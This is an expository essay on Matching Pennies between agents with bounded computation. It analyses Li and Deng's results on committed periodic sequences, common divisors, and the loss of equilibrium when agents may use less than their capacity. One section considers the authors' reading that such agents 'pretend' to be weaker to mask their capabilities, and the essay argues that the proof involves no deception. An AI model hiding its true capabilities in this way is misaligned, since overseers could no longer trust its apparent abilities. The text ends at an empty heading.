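# Matching Pennies between agents with limited computation: when equilibrium fails and what this says about AI agents

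## Matching Pennies, equilibrium and limits on computation

Matching Pennies is a two-player game in which each player picks heads or tails without seeing the other's pick. Player 1 wins if the picks match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Game theorists use it as the simplest case of pure conflict, in which one player's win is always the other's loss and a predictable player can be beaten every time. An equilibrium is, roughly, a pair of strategies where neither player has a reason to switch. In Matching Pennies, the only equilibrium is for each player to pick heads or tails with equal probability.

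A computer program with fixed memory and no source of randomness cannot simulate a fair coin toss. On its own, it can only follow a fixed pattern, and an opponent who knows the pattern can beat it. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) built a model of AI agents around this limitation and proved that Matching Pennies has no equilibrium in one version of the model. They expect such agents to keep adjusting their strategies against each other, and interpret that adjustment as trade.

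### Why fixed choices are unstable

The table gives the payoffs, with player 1's first in each cell.

| | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 picks tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A pure strategy is a plan of play with no random element, which in a single round means either heads or tails. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The four cells cover every pair of pure strategies, and none is a Nash equilibrium. If both players pick heads, player 2 gets 0 and would get 1 by switching to tails. That switch leads to the top right cell, where player 1 gets 0 and would get 1 by switching to tails as well. Both players now have tails, and player 2 gains by switching back to heads. This leads to the bottom left cell, where player 1 gains by switching back to heads, which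 returns both players to heads.

Many papers use payoffs of +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, which doesn't change the game strategically. A payoff of *x* on that scale corresponds to (*x* + 1)/2 on the scale used here, where any gain from switching is half as large.

### The fair coin

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Let player 1 play heads with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*. Then:

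- player 1 expects *q* from heads and 1 − *q* from tails;
- player 2 expects 1 − *p* from heads and *p* from tails.

If *q* is above 1/2, player 1 does best to play heads every time. Player 2 then does best to play tails every time, which makes *q* 0, a contradiction. If *q* is below 1/2, player 1 plays tails every time and player 2 answers with heads, which makes *q* 1, another contradiction. So *q* must be 1/2, and the same reasoning applied to player 2 gives *p* = 1/2. A player who alone changes strategy from there still has an expected payoff of 1/2, so neither can gain by changing.

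This is a fairly weak kind of stability, because player 1 would lose nothing by playing heads every time as long as player 2 kept tossing a coin. But tossing a coin protects a player, who then wins half the time on average whatever the other does. The value of the game is therefore 1/2, meaning that with mixed strategies player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of 1/2 and player 2 can prevent player 1 from averaging more. With pure strategies the two guarantees differ, since player 1 can be sure only of 0 and player 2 cannot be sure of holding player 1 to less than 1.

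Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, analyzes a less symmetric game, a penalty kick with invented but plausible scoring rates. If each player must stick to one direction, the kicker can guarantee 5 goals in ten attempts and the keeper can guarantee conceding no more than 8. If both players choose left and right with probability 0.416 each and the middle with probability 0.168, both guarantees become about 7.2. Mixing closes the gap between the guarantees as it does in Matching Pennies, but with unequal probabilities.

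Machines may only be able to come close to an equilibrium, so a looser standard is useful. A pair of strategies is an ε-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin and player 2 plays heads 60 per cent of the time. Player 1 earns 0.5 on average and could earn 0.6 by always playing heads, while player 2 cannot gain by changing strategy, so the pair is a 0.1-equilibrium. If both players instead choose a side with certainty, the loser could gain 1 by switching sides, which is the largest gain possible in this game.

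### What the existence theorems require

Matching Pennies has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, as does every finite game. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved this for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Émile Borel had tried to prove it earlier and failed, and according to Forgó he came to doubt that it was true. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, extended the result to games with any finite number of players, whether or not their interests are opposed. An earlier version of his proof had appeared in 1950. In two-player zero-sum games, Nash's equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies in the older theory.

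Nash's proof uses a rule for revising any combination of mixed strategies. For each player, the rule calculates how much more each pure strategy would earn than the player's current mixture, counting a shortfall as zero. It adds these gains to the corresponding probabilities, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The rule is continuous, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem a continuous map from this kind of space to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. At such a point, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Every mixture includes some pure strategy that earns no more than the mixture as a whole, so the rule adds nothing to its probability. If any other strategy offered a gain, rescaling would reduce that probability, and the point would change.

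The theorem has two conditions, "finite" and "mixed", and each of them does real work.

"Finite" means that each player has a finite list of pure strategies. If the lists are infinite, a game may have no equilibrium. In the standard example, from Abraham Wald in 1945, two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. For any ordinary mixed strategy, there is a number large enough to beat it at least 99 per cent of the time. Both players cannot win that often, so at least one can always do much better by switching, and no pair of strategies is close to stable. Capraro and Scarsini (2012), in *Existence of equilibria in countable games*, report Wald's more general finding that a value exists if at least one player's list is finite, but in general not if both are infinite.

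Wald's game does have an equilibrium if we widen the notion of probability so that each number can have probability zero even though the player is certain to name one. Capraro and Scarsini proved this, and *All Games Have Equilibria* (2026) works out the equilibrium payoffs, which range from one player always winning to the other always winning. Such an equilibrium is therefore of little help in predicting the result.

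The second condition, "mixed", is the one that Matching Pennies depends on. Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, treat randomness as a resource that a player can run short of. Playing the equilibrium for *n* rounds takes *n* random bits, one fresh coin toss per round. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, observes that zero-sum games typically have no equilibrium if the players cannot randomise. The exceptions are games such as those where each side has a single best move and gains nothing by hiding it.

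### Machines with limited memory

The number of pure strategies grows very quickly when a game is repeated. In ten rounds of Matching Pennies, a complete plan must specify an action after each of 1,023 possible records of the opponent's earlier picks, and the number of such plans has 308 digits. If the game never ends, no computer can carry out most plans, as Ben-Porath points out. This raises the question of what happens when players can use only the plans that a machine with limited capacity could carry out.

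Robert Aumann proposed using finite automata to distinguish simple strategies from complicated ones. Abraham Neyman, in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), and Ariel Rubinstein, in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986), independently applied them to repeated games. Li and Deng applied similar limits on computation to AI agents in 2025.

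A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that chooses an action in each state and then moves to another state. (The move may also lead back to the same state.) To describe one, list the states, say which comes first, assign an action to each, and say where the machine goes next for each action the opponent might take. Here is a two-state example for player 1:

| State | Action | Next state if player 2 picked heads | Next state if player 2 picked tails |
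|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | heads | A | B |
| B | tails | A | B |

After the first round, this machine copies player 2's previous move. Rubinstein uses the same design for "tit for tat" in the prisoner's dilemma. In Matching Pennies, it wins every round against an opponent who always plays heads. Against an opponent who alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads, it wins the first round and loses all the others, because the opponent never plays the same side twice in a row.

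Suppose the machine moves from A to B and from B to A whatever the opponent does. It then plays heads, tails, heads, tails without end. The period of such a sequence is the length of the block that it repeats, here 2. Any automaton that receives no information during play eventually repeats itself, because it has finitely many states and must return to one it has already been in, after which it goes through the same states again. A machine with *k* states is enough to play any sequence of period *k*, as Neyman notes in a later survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. Two automata that respond to each other also enter a joint cycle, no longer than the product of their numbers of states, so their long-run average payoffs are well defined.

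A player's capacity is the limit on the complexity of its play, measured by the longest period it can play or by its number of states. Li and Deng use periods and call the limit the "rationality level". The name could mislead, because the limit applies to the player's ability to carry out a strategy and does not affect how it chooses one. Ben-Porath states explicitly that the player can consider every strategy below the limit, and that one may picture an unlimited player who has to delegate the playing to a limited device. A program that could run a good strategy but has trouble finding one is a different case, and arguably more common in practice.

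Limiting players' capacity does not by itself remove equilibrium. With two states, two actions and a fixed starting state, there are 4 ways to assign actions and 16 ways to assign transitions, which gives 64 automata. Because this list is finite, Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium if players may choose a machine from it at random. Ben-Porath and Neyman both allow random choice, so the games they study have values. Li and Deng instead require each player to commit to one definite sequence. The sequences available to a player of given capacity also form a finite list, if we ignore the opening rounds, which do not affect the long-run average. Their model therefore fails to meet the theorem's condition that players can use mixed strategies.

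### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The players never reach equilibrium" can mean at least three things, and a proof of one is not a proof of the others.

Equilibrium failure can mean that no equilibrium exists, so in every available pair of strategies at least one player could gain by changing their own. This does not determine how the players behave over time. Two machines that run fixed sequences and never revise them will keep repeating those sequences, even if one could gain from a different choice. For the lack of an equilibrium to keep play changing, the players must also notice the available gain and act on it, and Li and Deng state that their framework does not model agents that adapt to what they have observed.

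Equilibrium can also fail in the sense that one exists but the players don't reach it, which depends on the rule they use to adjust. Nash used his revision rule as a step in a proof, but players who apply it repeatedly in Matching Pennies can fail to reach equilibrium. If player 1 starts at 51 per cent heads and player 2 at 50 per cent, one application leaves player 1 unchanged and moves player 2 to about 49.5 per cent. Further applications move the pair around the fair-coin point and, at first, further away from it. The fair-coin point is the fixed point that the theorem guarantees, but following the rule from a nearby point does not lead to it. Learning rules differ a good deal in whether they lead players to equilibrium.

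Finally, average play (the frequency of each action over all rounds so far) may settle while current play (the strategy in use in the present round) keeps changing. For example, if the loser switches after each round, play moves through the payoff table from both heads to heads and tails, then to both tails, then to tails and heads, and back to both heads. Over each cycle, both players show heads half the time and each wins half the rounds. Anyone who looked only at these totals would report the fair-coin equilibrium, even though the players change cells every round and an observer could predict each move.

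The difference between frequencies and sequences matters especially for Li and Deng, because they interpret a mixed strategy as the long-run frequencies of a sequence, an operation they call "folding". The alternating sequence folds to a fair coin, but unlike a fair coin, it loses every round against an opponent who knows the sequence and can match its timing.

Li and Deng prove that no equilibrium exists in Matching Pennies between idealised machines that fix their sequences before play begins. Deployed AI agents may meet the same counterpart many times and may be able to see what it did before. Does the result also apply to agents that meet repeatedly?

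## Committed sequences when agents must use their full capacity

Li and Deng's agents play each other forever but never see each other's moves. Li and Deng first study agents that must use all their capacity. For these agents, the existence of an equilibrium depends on whether the lengths of the two repeating blocks share a large common divisor.

### The committed-sequence game

In the committed-sequence game, each player picks an infinite sequence of actions in advance, and the players then play these sequences against each other. A player's payoff is the long-run average, meaning the average payoff over the first *N* rounds as *N* grows. Li and Deng call this the "unfolding game". Renault, Scarsini and Tomala had already studied the zero-sum version as the "off-line game" in *Playing off-line games with bounded rationality* (2007), though Li and Deng do not cite them.

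Li and Deng allow only sequences that settle into a repeating block, since a finite machine with no input can produce no others. Each player has a capacity τ, and in this version of the game the repeating block must have length τ. A player can still repeat a shorter block if its length divides τ, by writing it out enough times to fill the required length. For example, a player with τ = 6 can play heads (H) forever by repeating HHHHHH, or alternate heads and tails (T) by repeating HTHTHT, but cannot repeat HHTT because 4 does not divide 6.

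Li and Deng study capacities that are very large but finite, a condition they call "almost rational". They consider a series of games, *n* = 1, 2, 3, …, in which the capacities τ₁(*n*) and τ₂(*n*) grow without limit. In each game, each player chooses a sequence, and ε(*n*) is the most that either player could gain by switching to another permitted sequence. The players "reach" a Nash equilibrium if they can choose their sequences so that ε(*n*) tends to 0.

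Here "reach" means only that, with enough capacity, the players can hold a pair of sequences that leaves almost nothing to gain. It does not describe a process over time. The number *n* does not count rounds, no player's capacity grows during play, and the players in one game learn nothing from the game before.

### Periods 2 and 3

Li and Deng give a small example of the favourable case. Player 1 has a required period of 2 and repeats HT. Player 2 has a required period of 3 and repeats HTT. Both blocks start again together after six rounds, so the average over those six rounds is the long-run average.

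| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| Player 2 | H | T | T | H | T | T |
| Winner | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Winner if player 1 always plays T | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each player wins three rounds and averages 1/2. Player 1 could do better by always playing tails, which wins four rounds in six and averages 2/3. The example relies on shorter blocks here, because "always tails" is TT repeated. Player 1's other options are HH, which earns 1/3, and TH, which earns 1/2, so the largest possible gain is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Player 2 cannot gain, because each action in player 2's block meets H once and T once during the six rounds, so it wins once and loses once whether it is heads or tails. The pair is therefore a 1/6-equilibrium.

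Player 1's gain is small because its block has two actions and player 2's has three. Matching player 2 every time would take a block of three. With a block of two, each of player 1's positions coincides with player 2's first, second and third actions equally often. Player 1 therefore faces heads a third of the time and tails two-thirds of the time at each position, so tails is the best choice at both.

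The same thing happens whenever the two periods, *a* and *b*, are coprime, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides both. If a pair of positions, such as player 1's first and player 2's third, comes up in two different rounds, the number of rounds between them must be a multiple of both *a* and *b*. Because *a* and *b* are coprime, it must also be a multiple of *ab*. So no pair comes up twice within *ab* rounds, and since there are exactly *ab* pairs, each comes up once.

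Li and Deng prove that when the periods are coprime, the average payoffs and the largest possible gain are the same as in a single round between mixed strategies with the same frequencies as the blocks. The order of actions within a block therefore does not matter, and an opponent whose required period is odd cannot exploit an alternating sequence.

The remaining error comes from rounding. Player 2 cannot divide three actions evenly between heads and tails, and the nearest split is one to two. With periods of 100 and 101, player 1 can play 50 heads and 50 tails while player 2 plays 50 heads and 51 tails. Player 1 could then gain only 51/101 − 1/2 = 1/202, or about half a percentage point, by always playing tails. The error tends to 0 as the periods grow, and the players reach an equilibrium in Li and Deng's sense.

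### Equal periods

If both players have the same required period, each action in player 1's block always coincides with the action at the same position in player 2's block. Player 1 could therefore win every round by copying player 2's block, and player 2 could win every round by playing the opposite of each action in player 1's block.

The two average payoffs add up to 1, so at least one player averages 1/2 or less. That player could switch to a block that wins every round and averages 1, a gain of at least 1/2. For example, if player 1 repeats HT and player 2 repeats HH, each wins half the time. Either player could then gain 1/2 by switching, player 1 to HH or player 2 to TH.

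Extra capacity does not help here. The smallest possible gain is at least 1/2 whether both players have period 10 or period ten million, so ε(*n*) cannot tend to 0. The argument requires only that the winning block is among those the player could have committed to. Li and Deng explain it with a player who sees the opponent's action in each round and regrets the choice just made, but players in the model observe nothing.

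### The general condition

Most pairs of periods are neither equal nor coprime. Li and Deng's general theorem covers them all. Let gcd(τ₁, τ₂) be the greatest common divisor of the two periods, the largest whole number that divides both, and let min(τ₁, τ₂) be the shorter period. Players can reach an equilibrium in every two-player game with finitely many actions if and only if

gcd(τ₁, τ₂) / min(τ₁, τ₂) → 0

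as the capacities grow. Li and Deng call such periods "almost coprime". When the condition holds, they prove something stronger: for any mixed-strategy equilibrium of the single-round game, the players can find sequences whose frequencies approach it and whose average payoffs approach its payoffs. No equilibrium of the original game is lost by moving to committed sequences.

Their best-known result is a special case, for capacities so close together that their ratio tends to 1. Any number that divides both periods also divides their difference. If the periods differ, their greatest common divisor is therefore at most that difference, which is tiny compared with the periods, so the condition holds. If the periods are equal, their greatest common divisor is the period itself, so its ratio to the period is 1 and the condition fails. So when capacities are nearly equal in this sense, players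 can reach an equilibrium in every game exactly when their capacities differ at all but finitely many stages.

### Why common divisors matter

Suppose player 1 has period 4 and player 2 has period 6, so the greatest common divisor is 2. Because both periods are even, actions in odd positions of each player's block are always played in odd rounds, and actions in even positions in even rounds. The players are in effect playing two separate games, one in the odd rounds and one in the even rounds. In each game, player 1 chooses two actions and player 2 chooses three.

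The order of moves now matters again. If player 1 repeats HTHT, heads and tails come up equally often, but every odd round is heads and every even round is tails. Player 2 can answer with THTHTH and win every round. If player 1 repeats HHTT instead, the odd rounds go H, T, H, T and so do the even rounds. If player 2 then repeats HHTTTT, both the odd and the even rounds of that sequence go H, T, T. The odd rounds and the even rounds are then two separate games, each a copy of HT against HTT, and either player can gain at most 1/6.

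The proof extends this to any periods τ₁ and τ₂. If *g* is their greatest common divisor, each player's block divides into groups of *g* consecutive actions, which Li and Deng call "bundles". During a full cycle, every bundle of player 1 coincides with every bundle of player 2 exactly once, and each action always meets an action in the same position of the other player's bundle. The game therefore splits into *g* separate games. In each one, the players have τ₁/*g* and τ₂/*g* actions to fill, and these two numbers are coprime.

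Renault and colleagues had found the same grouping by studying best replies to a repeating sequence. Two actions in the reply whose positions differ by a multiple of *g* are played against the same set of opposing actions. An action that is best at one position is therefore also best at the other, so the player loses nothing by repeating a block of length *g*. If the periods are coprime, *g* is 1 and some constant sequence is a best reply.

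Li and Deng show that almost coprime periods are sufficient by starting from an equilibrium of the single-round game and rounding its probabilities to fractions that fit the period. Each player then plays all the repetitions of one action before starting the next, as in HHTT, so nearly every bundle contains only one kind of action. If a player uses *r* different actions, at most *r* − 1 bundles are mixed, which means at most one in Matching Pennies.

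The frequencies at each position in the bundle therefore differ from those of the whole block by at most about (*r* − 1) divided by the number of bundles. The shorter block contains min(τ₁, τ₂)/*g* bundles, which is the reciprocal of the theorem's ratio. If the ratio tends to 0, the number of bundles grows without limit, the frequencies approach the equilibrium probabilities in all *g* games at once, and the possible gains tend to 0.

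The converse is harder to prove because Li and Deng must rule out every pair of sequences, not just find one that works. If the ratio does not tend to 0, then at arbitrarily large capacities the shorter block still has no more than some fixed number of bundles, say four. The player with that block then shows heads at any given position either never or at least a quarter of the time. Li and Deng choose a modified Matching Pennies game whose only equilibrium has both players choose heads with a small probability, such as 5 per cent. The player can't get close to 5 per cent at any position, however large these capacities are.

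So at each position, at least one player could gain some fixed amount by changing their action. One of the players must be able to do this in at least half the positions, and changing their actions in those positions would gain them at least half that amount on average. This gain does not shrink as capacities grow, so there is no equilibrium in the limit.

### Periods *n* and 2*n*

Li and Deng's general theorem doesn't support the word "only" in their summary that a stable outcome is reached only when agents have "slightly different computational power". Similarity in computational power is the wrong criterion for stability.

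Suppose player 1's required period is *n* and player 2's is 2*n*, which gives player 2 twice the capacity. Player 1's block fits into player 2's exactly twice, so player 2 could write it out twice, reverse every action and win every round.

Player 1 cannot always do the same, because each action in player 1's block coincides with two actions of player 2, and these may differ. But player 1 can always get at least 1/2 by playing the side that player 2 shows more often in every round. So whatever sequences the players hold, player 2 could get 1 by switching and player 1 could get at least 1/2, a total of at least 3/2. Their actual payoffs add up to 1, so their possible gains add up to at least 1/2, and at least one player can gain 1/4 or more.

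For example, let player 1 repeat HT and player 2 repeat HHTT. Both blocks are half heads, and each player wins half the rounds. Player 1 can't improve on this, but player 2 could switch to THTH and win every round. A finer calculation raises the general bound from 1/4 to 1/3, though any fixed positive bound would rule out an equilibrium in the limit.

Adding one unit to player 2's capacity reverses the result. The numbers *n* and 2*n* + 1 are always coprime, because any number that divides *n* also divides 2*n*, so it can divide 2*n* + 1 only if it is 1. The table compares the four cases in Matching Pennies.

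| Required periods | Greatest common divisor | Divided by the shorter period | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* and *n* | *n* | 1 | always at least 1/2 |
| *n* and *n* + 1 | 1 | 1/*n* | can be as low as 1/(2*n*) or less |
| *n* and 2*n* | *n* | 1 | always at least 1/4 |
| *n* and 2*n* + 1 | 1 | 1/*n* | can be as low as 1/(2*n*) or less |

An agent with capacity 1,000 can come very close to equilibrium with an agent of capacity 1,001 or 2,001, but not with one of capacity 1,000 or 2,000, because those capacities have a large common divisor with 1,000. We can at least try to measure how much two real AI systems differ in memory or computing power, but whether their capacities have a large common divisor seems to make sense only inside the model.

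### The condition for Matching Pennies alone

The theorem covers all finite two-player games at once. When its condition fails, some game has no equilibrium in the limit, but that game need not be ordinary Matching Pennies.

If the required periods are 2*n* and *n*(2*n* + 1), their greatest common divisor is *n*, so the shorter block always has two bundles and the ratio stays at 1/2. In Matching Pennies, player 1 can nevertheless play *n* heads and then *n* tails, which gives one head and one tail at every position. Player 2 has 2*n* + 1 bundles and can fill *n* of them with heads and *n* + 1 with tails. Player 2 then cannot gain by deviating, and player 1 can gain only 1/(4*n* + 2), which tends to 0 as *n* grows. The players reach an equilibrium even though their periods are not almost coprime.

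Two bundles are enough here because the equilibrium of Matching Pennies is an even split, which an even number of bundles can produce exactly. Renault and colleagues use the fact that frequencies based on an odd number *p* of actions must miss 1/2 by at least 1/(2*p*). The two players' numbers of bundles are coprime, so at least one player has an odd number and cannot produce an exact even split. Therefore, no pair of required periods, however large, gives Matching Pennies an exact equilibrium. For the possible gain to tend to 0, any odd number of bundles must grow without limit. With periods *n* and *n*, or *n* and 2*n*, at least one player has a single bundle at every stage, so the error never shrinks.

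The successes also depend on the rule that agents must fill their whole block. When player 1 repeats HT, player 2 could win every round by repeating TH. Player 2 may do this with capacity 2 but not with capacity 3, because whole copies of TH can't fill a block of 3.

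## Agents that may use less than their full capacity

Li and Deng next let a player with capacity τ repeat a block of any length from 1 to τ, instead of exactly τ. Player 2 can then answer HT with TH even with capacity 3. They prove that Matching Pennies has no equilibrium under this rule. For any two capacities and any choice of sequences, at least one player could gain 1/3 or more by switching to another sequence.

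Letting players use less than their full capacity can take them far from equilibrium, even if they were very close to it under the old rule. With required periods of 100 and 101, the players could hold sequences from which neither could gain more than 1/202 by switching. If player 2 may use less than its full capacity, it can drop from 101 to 100, play the opposite of each of player 1's actions and win every round instead of half of them, which raises the largest possible gain to 1/2.

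### Copying and flipping

The proof needs only two deviations. For any pair of sequences, let the longer player be the one whose block is at least as long as the other's, and let *v* be that player's average payoff. The other player then averages 1 − *v*.

The player with the longer block can switch to one of the same length as the opponent's. As with equal required periods, player 1 could then win every round by copying the opponent's block, and player 2 by playing the opposite of each move in it. The player who switches therefore gains 1 − *v*. The new block is never longer than the old one, so it is within the player's capacity.

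The other player can keep the same block length and flip every action. This swaps that player's wins and losses, raising their payoff from 1 − *v* to *v*, a gain of 2*v* − 1.

| Longer player's payoff *v* | Longer player's gain from copying or reversing | Other player's gain from flipping | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
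| 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

As *v* rises, the first gain falls and the second grows. Both equal 1/3 at *v* = 2/3, and at any other *v* one of them is larger. This bound of 1/3 does not depend on the size of the agents' capacities.

No larger bound would hold for all capacities. Suppose player 1 has capacity 3 and repeats HHT, while player 2 has capacity 2 and always plays heads. Player 1 wins two rounds in three and could gain 1/3 by always playing heads. Player 2 wins one round in three and could also gain 1/3 by always playing tails. No repeating block of two moves would do better for player 2. Because 2 and 3 are coprime, each position in the block meets two heads and one tail over six rounds, so tails is the best choice at both positions. The pair is therefore a 1/3-equilibrium, but not an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1/3.

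Similar pairs come close to 1/3 at larger capacities. If the capacities are 101 and 100, player 1 can repeat 67 heads and 34 tails while player 2 always plays heads. The largest possible gain is then 34/101, or about 0.337.

When the capacities are equal, the bound rises to 1/2, because either player can line up with the other whatever lengths they have chosen. Equal agents already faced this bound when they had to use their full capacity, so the option to use less does not make things worse for them, and only agents with different capacities lose their equilibrium.

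### What a longer block can secure

Renault and colleagues had analysed the same game, with a free choice of period up to a limit, almost two decades earlier. They asked how much player 1, with capacity *n*, can guarantee by committing to one sequence if player 2, with capacity *m*, then chooses the best available reply. They did not ask whether an equilibrium exists.

If *n* is no larger than *m*, player 1 cannot guarantee winning any rounds, because player 2 can reverse any block that player 1 chooses. If *n* is larger, player 1 can choose a block too long for player 2 to reverse. When *m* = 2, player 1 secures 1/3 of the rounds by repeating HTT. Player 2's best reply is to play heads every time, which wins two rounds in three, and a block of two does no better for the reason given above. Player 1 secures 1/2 by repeating HHTT. Each position in player 2's block of two then meets one head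 and one tail, so player 2 wins half the rounds with any such block, and also with a constant sequence.

Longer blocks are not always safer, because player 2 may be able to exploit them with a shorter repeating block. Suppose player 1's block has length *k* and player 2 repeats a block of length *k*/*p*. Each position in player 2's block then meets *p* of player 1's actions. If *p* is odd, those actions cannot split evenly between heads and tails, so player 2 can hold player 1 to at most 1/2 − 1/(2*p*). Player 2 therefore wants the smallest odd *p* that keeps *k*/*p* within its capacity.

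Let *P*(*k*, *m*) be the smallest odd number *p* that divides *k* and makes *k*/*p* at most *m*, or infinity if no such number exists. Player 1 chooses the length *k* that makes *P* as large as possible, and the most that player 1 can guarantee is

*V*(*n*, *m*) = 1/2 − 1/(2 × max *P*(*k*, *m*)),

where the maximum runs over all *k* up to *n*. The table works this out for an opponent with capacity 4.

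| Player 1's capacity | Best block length | *P* | Payoff that player 1 can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | any | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2/5 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 2/5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 3/7 |
| 8 or more | 8 | infinite | 1/2 |

Capacity 6 is no better than capacity 5. Against a block of six, player 2 can use a block of two, so that each position in the shorter block meets three of player 1's actions, and player 1 can secure only 1/3. A block of eight avoids this because 8 has no odd divisor except 1 and player 2 cannot use a block of eight. Player 1 can then secure exactly 1/2 by playing four heads followed by four tails. Any power of two above *m* works too, and there is always one no greater than 2*m*. Twice the opponent's capacity is therefore always enough to secure the full value of Matching Pennies.

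Renault and colleagues prove that in other zero-sum games, a player with twice the opponent's capacity *m* can secure the value of the game up to an error of order 1/*m*. They use Bertrand's postulate, the theorem that for every *m* of at least 2 there is a prime number between *m* and 2*m*. Player 1 repeats a block of that prime length, filled with actions in nearly the proportions of an optimal mixed strategy. Every period player 2 can use is coprime with that prime, so some constant sequence is a best reply, and against it only the proportions of player 1's actions matter. The next prime above *m* also works, so capacity 101 is enough against capacity 100.

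A player 1 with no limit can secure the value of the game against every opponent that repeats a block of moves, using a single sequence that never settles into repeating one block. Renault and colleagues build such a sequence from blocks of increasing prime length, repeating each block many times before moving to the next.

The paper also uses a second measure of complexity, recall, which is the number of a player's own past actions that determine its next one. With equal recall, player 1 can again guarantee nothing. One extra unit secures 1/2 when the opponent has recall 0 or 1, but only 3/7 when the opponent has recall 2. Player 1 gets the 3/7 by repeating HHHTTHT, which has four heads, three tails and a prime period that an opponent with recall 2 can't synchronize with. As both players' recall grows, the guarantee from one extra unit approaches 1/2 again, because that unit always doubles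 the longest period a player can produce.

Copying and flipping require no additional recall, so the bound of 1/3 also applies to this measure. The failure of equilibrium does not seem to be an artefact of counting periods.

### Safe sequences and winning sequences

No equilibrium exists here, even though one player can secure the value of the game. Only the player with the larger capacity has this guarantee, and that player can do much better against any particular sequence. Suppose player 1 has capacity 8 and player 2 has capacity 4. Player 1 can guarantee 1/2, but can also match any one sequence that player 2 might choose and get 1, so player 2 can guarantee nothing.

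Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 12*, prove that if a zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium, the most that player 1 can guarantee equals the lowest payoff to which player 2 can be sure of holding player 1. Here the first number is 1/2 and the second is 1, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. In a single round of Matching Pennies without randomness, the numbers are 0 and 1, so extra capacity halves the gap.

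With capacities 4 and 2, player 1 can't use the same sequence both to win every round and to stay safe if player 2 switches sequences. Suppose player 1 repeats HHTT and player 2 repeats HT. Player 1 wins half the rounds and is safe, because no block player 2 can repeat wins more than half the rounds against HHTT. To win every round, player 1 must switch to HT, which is short enough for player 2 to beat by switching to TH.

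The size of the gap already implies that at least one player could gain 1/4 or more. If player 1 currently averages *v*, player 1 could gain 1 − *v* and player 2 could gain at least *v* − 1/2. These add up to 1/2, so one of them must be at least 1/4. Li and Deng get 1/3 because flipping every action is a stronger reply when player 2 is losing badly. For both gains to be 1/4, player 1 would have to win three-quarters of the rounds, but player 2 could then gain 1/2 by flipping.

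Li and Deng leave open what happens in games other than Matching Pennies when agents may use less than their full capacity. A partial answer for zero-sum games comes from comparing the payoff from best replies with the value of the game. The player with the larger capacity can always choose the best reply to each of the opponent's actions, while the opponent can always hold that player to the value with some constant sequence. If the payoff from best replies always exceeds the value by some fixed amount, no equilibrium exists, even in the limit.

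In Forgó's penalty kick game, for example, the kicker can score at least 8 goals in ten against any definite choice of direction by the goalkeeper, while the value of the game is about 7.2. If the kicker has the larger capacity, the gap is about 0.8 goals in ten attempts, so one side can always gain about 0.4 or more. But using less than full capacity does no harm in games with an equilibrium in pure strategies, such as the prisoner's dilemma. Both players can repeat their equilibrium action forever, because no sequence of any length does better against a constant opponent than the best constant reply.

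### Are the agents pretending?

Li and Deng give a different explanation of their theorem, in which agents that use less than their full capacity are "pretending" to be computationally weaker than they are, perhaps to mask their true capabilities. An agent then cannot infer an opponent's strategy from the opponent's maximum power, since the opponent may be playing something much simpler. On their account, this uncertainty prevents equilibrium.

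The proof involves no uncertainty or deception. To test whether a pair of sequences is an equilibrium, we hold one sequence fixed and ask what the other player could gain against it, so neither player has to infer the other's sequence or capacity. The players also never see each other's actions, so a player could not look weak to its opponent by using a short block. Under-use matters because the stronger player can shorten its block to line up with a particular short sequence played by the weaker one.

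Players could not restore equilibrium by announcing their capacities, as they could if uncertainty about capacity were the cause. The theorem holds for any two capacities, including ones that both players know exactly. A binding promise to use the full capacity would often restore equilibrium, as the results for required periods show.

*Complexity and Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (Hu, 2008) studies infinitely repeated zero-sum games in which each player has a set of functions it can compute. These players are far more powerful than finite automata, since each can compute at least everything that a computer program with unlimited time and memory could. In one version, the players fix their sequences of actions in advance and observe nothing, as in Li and Deng's model.

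Hu shows that this version of Matching Pennies has no equilibrium if player 1 can compute everything that player 2 can and more. Player 1 could match any sequence that player 2 chose, so in equilibrium player 1's average payoff would have to be 1. Player 2 also couldn't gain by switching sequences, so player 1's sequence would have to average 1 against constant heads and against constant tails. It would then have to be heads almost all the time and tails almost all the time, which is impossible.

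Equilibrium returns when each player can produce a sequence that is complex enough for the other. Roughly, this means that the other player cannot describe the opening stretch of the sequence in a form much shorter than the stretch itself. Hu (2014), in *Unpredictability of complex (pure) strategies*, reports that under a condition of this kind, an equilibrium exists with the payoffs of the single-round game, and all equilibrium strategies are unpredictable.

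Hu's theorem does not apply directly to players with finite blocks, but their results follow a similar pattern. When players must use coprime periods, they share only the constant sequences. Each player has many sequences that the other can't match, and an equilibrium exists in the limit. When the required periods are *n* and 2*n*, the second player can play every sequence that the first can, and equilibrium fails. If players may instead choose any period up to their capacity, this kind of overlap always occurs, because the player with the larger capacity can play every sequence that the other can.

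### What pretending would require

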